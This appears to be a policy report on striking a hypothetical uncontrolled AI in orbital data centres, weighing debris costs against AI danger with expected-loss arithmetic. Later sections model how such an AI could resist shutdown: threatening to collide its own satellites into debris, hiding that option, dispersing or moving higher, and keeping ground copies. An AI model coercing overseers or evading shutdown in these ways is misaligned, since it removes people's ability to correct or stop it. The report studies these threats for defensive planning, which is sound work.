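Debris would probably not protect an AI-controlled installation from a government that saw the AI as a serious threat to the world. Even if the debris ruined the whole space economy for ten years, the loss would be smaller than the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing ten years of world output. Debris is a stronger deterrent when the evidence of danger is weak and the government has time to wait.

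An AI in orbit beyond human control is hypothetical, because people run all the data centres now in orbit and would run the ones companies have planned.

### What might be there to hit

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites. Riley (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* that SpaceX will lose the licence unless it has one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, has said the first satellite could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027. Wall (2026) reports in *The heart of Starmind* that Nvidia unveiled the satellites' computing platform on 1 December.

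Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that each 3,000 kg satellite measures 70 to 75 metres, about the length of a large airliner.

Other projects are smaller. The figures below come from Riley, Lewis, *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (NSDPI, University of Virginia, 2026), and Akhavan-Tafti's *Google’s plan to put data centers in the sky* (2025).

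| Project | Planned satellites | Altitude | In orbit by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | 500–1,002 km | None |
| Starcloud | 87,996 | Low Earth orbit | At least one test satellite |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km | None reported |
| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km | None reported |
| Three-Body (China) | Over 2,000 | Low Earth orbit | At least 12 |
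| Suncatcher (Google) | 81 in one cluster | About 650 km | None reported; two prototypes due by early 2027 |

The satellites launched so far are modest. Starcloud's first one has a mass of about 50 kg. *Space race or space divide*, in The Space Review, reports that the company used it to train an AI model in December 2025, the first such training in space. The 12 Chinese satellites were launched in May 2025, and Forethought reports that they have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3.

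Many of these projects would fly higher than the 500 to 600 km that Leicht expected for orbital data centres. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, and SpaceX must file a final plan before it launches any into the four higher bands. Canales (2026) notes in *Starmind* that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km. A fragment heavy enough to shatter a satellite stays up for about 25 years at 650 km, compared with four or five years at 550 km. Strikes on these installations would therefore leave much longer-lasting debris than strikes at Starlink's altitude.

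Starmind may never approach a million satellites. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, but once worked for Viasat, which asked the FCC to reject the plan. A million satellites would weigh 3 million tonnes. Forethought assumes that a fully reusable Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, could carry 150 tonnes, so the full fleet would need 20,000 launches. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and at that rate the work would take nearly 140 years. Starcloud has raised $250 million, but Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, expects it to have trouble booking rockets once SpaceX retires the Falcon 9 in 2028.

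Forethought is more optimistic about orbital data centres, which it thinks probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could house much of the new capacity built in the 2030s. That forecast assumes no transformative AI, but an AI able to take over an installation might also speed up the construction of more orbital data centres.

### Existing views on attacking AI in orbit

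Few authors have discussed an attack on an AI-controlled installation in orbit. Leicht comes closest, asking how a government could stop an AI on satellites that no longer responded and finding few options besides shooting at them.

The Lowy Institute considers wartime attacks on orbital data centres that people still control. It warns that states might see an attack on one as part of a wider campaign against their space systems. It wants governments to settle the legal status of these satellites before anyone launches them, and to treat a purely civilian data centre differently from one that helps to aim weapons.

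Most work on attacking AI systems considers targets on the ground. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "Mutually Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, arguing that states racing for AI supremacy have growing reasons to attack a rival's AI project pre-emptively, with cyberattacks or physical force. The essay *To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls this the best attempt so far at an international framework for deterrence in AI, but argues that it fails when compared closely with nuclear deterrence. MAIM concerns an AI that a rival state is building, so an attacker would have to fear that state's retaliation. An AI outside anyone's control might have no state willing to defend it.

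No analyst appears to have weighed the harm from debris against the danger from an AI in orbit. The comparison of targets and the threshold probabilities below are therefore this report's own inferences from the breakup formula and the strike inequality.

### One large structure

NSDPI describes a "monolithic" data centre as a single large satellite with solar panels kilometres long. All the computing happens in one place, so damage to one subsystem could disable the whole platform. Long panels also bend and oscillate, which would make it harder for the satellite to move out of the way.

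One well-aimed strike might be enough to disable an installation, but much of the structure would be a poor target. *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 200,000 square metres (2.15 million square feet) of radiators. A hole in one part would do little harm if the rest could keep working. An attacker would have to hit the computers, or something they all depended on, and might need several attempts.

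The debris would be unlikely to finish off a damaged structure. A 50 kg projectile that broke part of a 500-tonne structure would release about 156,000 pieces over 1 cm. If they spread through a shell 500 km thick and the structure exposed 65,000 square metres to them, the number of hits would be:

5.2 × 10⁻⁷ per km³ × 10 km/s × 0.065 km² × 3.16 × 10⁷ s ≈ 11 a year.

Most of those hits would only make holes in panels. A compact structure of the same mass, exposing 5,000 square metres, would take fewer than one hit a year. If the first strike failed, the attacker would have to fire again.

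### A tight cluster

Google's Suncatcher design puts 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours less than 200 metres apart. The satellites have to fly this close together to exchange data fast enough to work as one computer. Akhavan-Tafti, a space scientist, warns that one impact could send a satellite into its neighbours and start a chain of collisions that destroys the whole cluster.

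A rough calculation supports part of this warning. Suppose that each satellite has a mass of one tonne and exposes 40 square metres. If one shatters, the formula gives about 47,000 pieces over 1 cm. If they fly off evenly in all directions, the number that hit a neighbour 200 metres away is:

47,000 × 40 m² ÷ (4π × (200 m)²) ≈ 4.

Shattering a satellite at the centre of a flat, evenly spaced cluster would cause about 50 such hits within seconds, half of them on the seven or so nearest satellites.

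But these fragments would be slow, because the satellite they came from was moving along with its neighbours. They would typically fly apart at 100 to a few hundred metres per second. At 200 metres per second, a fragment carries only 20 joules per gram, so it would need twice the mass of the satellite it hit to reach the shattering threshold. The fragments could break solar cells and pierce fuel tanks, but they could not shatter one neighbour after another. Fragments of the weapon, however, would still be moving at up to 10 km/s, fast enough to shatter any satellite directly behind the one the weapon hit.

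The cluster might still stop working as a single computer. The surviving satellites would have to move apart to avoid damaged ones drifting among them. Akhavan-Tafti notes that the current design has no system for avoiding debris. Once the satellites were too far apart, their data links would slow down. An AI on board might then lose most of its ability to run large tasks, though it could perhaps keep working on separate satellites or bring the cluster back together later.

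A strike on one of the cluster's 81 satellites would leave about 900 pieces over 10 cm, about as many as a strike on an ordinary satellite of the same mass. Shattering all 81 would leave about 74,000 pieces, close to the number from a completely shattered 500-tonne structure, even though the cluster has less than a fifth of the mass.

### A constellation of thousands

NSDPI concludes that no single strike can neutralise a constellation, because the remaining satellites can take over the work of the lost ones. An attacker relying on direct hits would need nearly one interceptor for each satellite it wanted to destroy. No state has shot down more than one satellite at a time.

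Debris from the satellites an attacker destroyed would disable some of the others. By the earlier estimate, shattering one 3-tonne satellite initially causes about ten hits a year on the bodies of 10,000 others, or 0.1% of them. The percentage would be the same for a million satellites, because each satellite's risk depends on the amount of debris, not the number of other satellites. Shattering about 700 satellites could therefore disable half of the rest within a year, whatever the size of the constellation.

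That estimate holds only at high altitude. At 800 km a typical 1 cm fragment stays in orbit for four years, but at 550 km it falls within weeks, so an attacker there would need to shatter many more objects.

The number could also be higher because of the orbits data centres use. Lewis notes that to stay in sunlight, they need orbits that pass over each place at particular local times. Most of the satellites would then travel in nearly the same plane and direction, and so would the fragments at first. The fragments would hit satellites at lower speeds, but because they would be packed more closely, they would hit about as often as if they were spread out. At 800 km, a fragment that gained 100 metres per second would take about five years to drift into a plane where it met the constellation head-on.

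Shattering 700 satellites would create about 1.5 million pieces over 10 cm, more than 20 times ESA's estimate for everything of that size now in orbit.

| Target | Strikes needed | Pieces over 10 cm | Would debris finish off the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-tonne structure | One to several | 3,000 if partly broken, 96,000 if wholly shattered | Probably not |
| Cluster of 81 one-tonne satellites | One to a few | 900 for each satellite shattered | It might disable the nearest ones |
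| 10,000 or more satellites of 3 tonnes | About 700 at high altitude, more lower down | About 1.5 million | Partly, over a year or more |

Debris would therefore restrain an attacker most when the target was a large constellation at high altitude. But such a constellation would also be the hardest to destroy, so the number of satellites would probably protect it more than debris would.

### How dangerous would the AI have to be?

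Under the strike inequality, an attacker should fire if the loss it can expect to prevent (pL) exceeds its share of the harm from debris (sD) plus everything else it would lose by firing (R). When the target is an AI, p is the chance that the AI would cause the loss if left alone (d) multiplied by the chance that the strike would stop it (e).

To make the strongest case for debris as a restraint, suppose that a strike destroyed the entire space economy for ten years. Gopalan and Honnappa put that economy at a record $686 billion in 2025, so D would be $6.86 trillion. This is almost certainly too high for a strike in low Earth orbit, because the figure includes satellite television from geostationary orbit and services that use GPS, and debris from low orbit would reach few of those satellites.

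Suppose that the AI threatened ten years of world output. At roughly $120 trillion a year, L would be $1,200 trillion. If the attacker bore all the debris costs, the strike was certain to work and there were no other costs, a strike would be worthwhile when:

d > 6.86 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 0.6%, or about one chance in 175.

Even if D were five times as large, the threshold would rise only to 2.9%. D could be too low because the space economy's revenue may understate what people would lose. Gopalan and Honnappa cite an estimate that losing GPS alone would cost about $1 billion a day, which over a year is more than half of that revenue. The loss could also last longer than ten years at altitudes where debris stays up for centuries.

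A more realistic D is far smaller. By the earlier estimate, a shattered 500-tonne structure could initially disable about 500 satellites a year in a fleet of 10,000. If the debris disabled 1,000 satellites in total and each cost $10 million to replace, D would be $10 billion and the threshold would be less than one in 100,000. Nobody can estimate the danger from an AI that precisely, so debris would hardly affect the decision.

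| Debris cost | Other costs | Chance that the strike works | Danger that would justify a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | 100% | 0.0008% |
| $6.86 trillion | None | 100% | 0.6% |
| $6.86 trillion | $12 trillion | 100% | 1.6% |
| $34 trillion | None | 100% | 2.9% |
| $6.86 trillion | None | 10% | 5.7% |

The $12 trillion in other costs represents a 1% chance that the strike starts a war as costly as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. That risk would restrain an attacker more than losing the entire space economy for a decade. The chance of success matters even more. If a campaign against a large constellation had only a 10% chance of stopping the AI, the danger would have to be ten times as likely to justify it as it would if success were certain.

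High stakes outweigh the damage from debris because that damage is limited. Debris can destroy at most what people have in orbit and the services that depend on it, which together are a small part of the world economy. People could lose everything they have to an uncontrolled AI. If the AI might kill everyone, L would be far more than ten years of output and the threshold would be even lower.

These numbers don't mean that a government should fire whenever someone suggests a 1% risk. The same arithmetic would justify attacking many things that pose a small chance of disaster, including a rival's laboratories on the ground. Governments can't reliably tell a 0.1% danger from a 1% danger, and a strike could provoke an AI that would otherwise have done nothing. A government might reasonably demand much stronger evidence before attacking, but then uncertainty and the risk of war would be restraining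 it more than the debris.

### Why debris matters more at first

A government has less reason to strike now if it can strike later. The inequality for the navy that could wait also applies here, with d replacing the chance of war.

Suppose that waiting for better evidence would lower a strike's chance of success from 90% to 85%. If debris costs $6.86 trillion, the high estimate, and there are no other costs, the government should strike now only if the danger is above about 10%. The threshold was 0.6% when the only choices were to strike now or never, so the option to wait makes restraint reasonable at much higher levels of danger.

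That restraint weakens if the target is growing quickly. If waiting would let a few satellites become thousands, cutting the chance of success from 90% to 10%, the threshold falls to 0.7%. The launch limits that Canales describes would slow such growth and give governments more time, unless the AI could build satellites in space.

People could also use that time to weaken the installation without creating debris. Most of Starmind's communications would pass through optical links to other satellites, including Starlink, so SpaceX might be able to isolate an AI by refusing to relay its data. An AI in control of the satellites could presumably ignore emergency commands sent to their backup radio. Refusing to launch replacements would work more slowly. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses about 9% of its computing power a year because nobody can repair it. At that rate, it would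 have 62% left after five years and 39% after ten. Withholding replacements would therefore help against an AI that was dangerous only in the long run, but not against one that could do its damage within weeks.

Early evidence would also be hard to interpret. A satellite that stops obeying commands may have a software fault, a broken antenna or an intruder in its control system. The Lowy Institute recommends crisis channels between governments, cloud companies and satellite operators, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The same channels could help people work out whether an AI had taken control.

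But evidence can accumulate quickly. Suppose a government puts the probability of a dangerous AI at 0.1%, and then the satellites do something that is 50 times as likely from a dangerous AI as from a harmless fault. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to about 5%, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 71%. Within a day or two, the government could go from having good reason to wait to having good reason to fire, even though the expected debris would be as strong a reason not to fire as it was at the start.

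### Could an AI use debris as a threat?

An AI that ran only in orbit would have its own reasons to avoid debris, because a cascade of collisions would damage its computers, its solar panels and the satellites that connected it to the Earth. It might therefore try to keep its orbits clean and avoid provoking a strike. People and the AI would then both have something to lose from fighting in orbit, but this shared interest would not stop the AI from doing harm on the ground.

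An AI that could survive without its satellites would be in a stronger position, because it could threaten to create debris unless people left it alone. It would not need a missile, because it could time one satellite to hit another where their orbits cross. To adjust the timing, a satellite at 550 km could change its speed by about half a metre per second, which would shift it some 140 km along its orbit each day. A working target could usually dodge, but the AI could make two of its own satellites collide. By the breakup formula, a collision between two 3-tonne satellites would create about 3,500 pieces over 10 cm, twice as many as radars catalogued from Cosmos 1408.

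The threat would give an attacker another reason not to strike, because the attacker would be responsible, in effect, for whatever the AI did in response. It might work on a government that thought the danger was slight or cared mainly about its own satellites. It would be much less likely to work on one that took the danger seriously, because the threat could add at most the loss of everything in low orbit to D, and the $6.86 trillion estimate already exceeds that loss.

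An AI that threatened to ruin low Earth orbit unless people obeyed it would also remove much of the doubt about whether it was dangerous. If the threat raised a government's estimate of the probability that the AI was dangerous from 0.1% to 20%, it would do far more to justify a strike than to deter one. An AI that understood this would have reason to keep the option secret until people were already preparing to attack, but the threat could not deter anyone while it remained secret.

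Carrying out the threat might also harm the AI. Even if it had computers elsewhere, it might use satellites to communicate or to sell services. An automatic system that crashed the satellites if they lost contact with the AI would make the threat more believable, but an ordinary communications failure could then start the collisions.

### Disagreement among states

Governments would probably disagree about how dangerous the AI was, and they would have different amounts to lose in orbit. A selfish government would count only its own share of both the debris cost and the catastrophe. With the high estimate of debris costs and a strike that was certain to work, the thresholds for two hypothetical states would be:

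| State | Share of world output | Share of debris cost | Danger that would justify a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major space power | 25% | 60% | 1.4% |
| State with little in orbit | 2% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

A state with little in orbit should be willing to fire when the danger is nearly 50 times smaller than it would have to be for a state with many satellites. Debris therefore restrains the states best able to judge what is happening in orbit more than it restrains those with few satellites and little information.

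Also, only one government would have to decide to strike. Four states have shown that they can destroy a satellite with a missile. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a strike was necessary, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or almost 19%. Their judgements would not be fully independent, since they would see some of the same evidence and consult one another, but having more states with this ability would still make a mistaken strike more likely.

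Other governments could threaten to punish whoever fired. The owner's government would be the most likely to do this, especially if it believed it could regain control of the installation. NSDPI describes Three-Body as part of China's military and intelligence strategy, so a foreign strike on an AI that had taken over those satellites could look like an attack on the Chinese armed forces. A joint decision to strike would lower that risk, but it would take time, and governments whose companies had satellites nearby would have reason to overstate their doubts.

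Debris could also harm countries without satellites. The Space Review argues that developing countries would share the orbital risks of data centres they didn't own, and would have no meaningful say if those data centres became targets in a war. Many developing countries rely on other countries' satellites for weather forecasts and farm planning. Their losses would restrain an attacker only if it cared about those countries or needed their support.

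### Customers who depend on the installation

Even without the risk of debris, concern about disrupting an installation's customers could delay a strike. Tokos reports that the AI company Anthropic has expressed interest in orbital data centres through a partnership with SpaceX, and that Google was in talks with SpaceX about developing them. If banks, hospitals or armed forces came to rely on such a data centre, destroying it would immediately interrupt their work, while the danger from the AI might still look uncertain.

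These losses belong in R in the inequality. If the installation provided services worth $200 billion a year, losing them for ten years would cost $2 trillion and raise the threshold by less than 0.2 percentage points. The political effect could be larger, because the losses would fall on a few well-organised companies that knew they would lose money. Some of these companies would also be advising the government on whether the AI was dangerous.

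But customers could not count on the services of an installation that people no longer controlled. The Space Review points out that access to private satellites can end for political reasons, as when American pressure led companies to stop selling images of the region around the conflict between the United States and Iran. An AI in control of an installation could cut off its customers just as suddenly, or threaten to. That risk would give them a reason to find other suppliers, and once they had, they would no longer need to leave the AI alone to keep those services.

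### Copies on the ground

An AI is software, so destroying an installation achieves little if the same program is running elsewhere. In Forethought's slow scenario, companies put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit in 2031, while forecasts for new data centres on the ground reach perhaps 100 gigawatts by 2030. If an AI's computing were split between orbit and the ground in those proportions, destroying everything in orbit would remove only about 4% of it.

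An AI running in orbit is likely to have a copy on the ground at first. Forethought expects slow links between satellites to limit early orbital data centres to running models that companies have trained on the ground. NSDPI, however, lists training among the most promising early uses because it can tolerate communication delays. Even a model trained in orbit would probably have copies on the ground, since its developers would want backups and customers would want to use it.

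Suppose a strike has an 80% chance of destroying an installation, but there is only a 5% chance that no copy of the AI survives elsewhere. The strike then has a 4% chance of stopping the AI, and with the high estimate of debris costs, the danger would have to be above 14% to justify the strike. If people had already found and shut down every copy on the ground, the chance of success would rise to 80% and the threshold would fall to 0.7%.

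A government would therefore do better to shut down the AI's copies on the ground first, where it can send in troops or cut the power without creating orbital debris. But an AI that saw those copies disappearing could expect a strike in orbit next and use the time to move to a higher orbit, disperse or carry out its threats.
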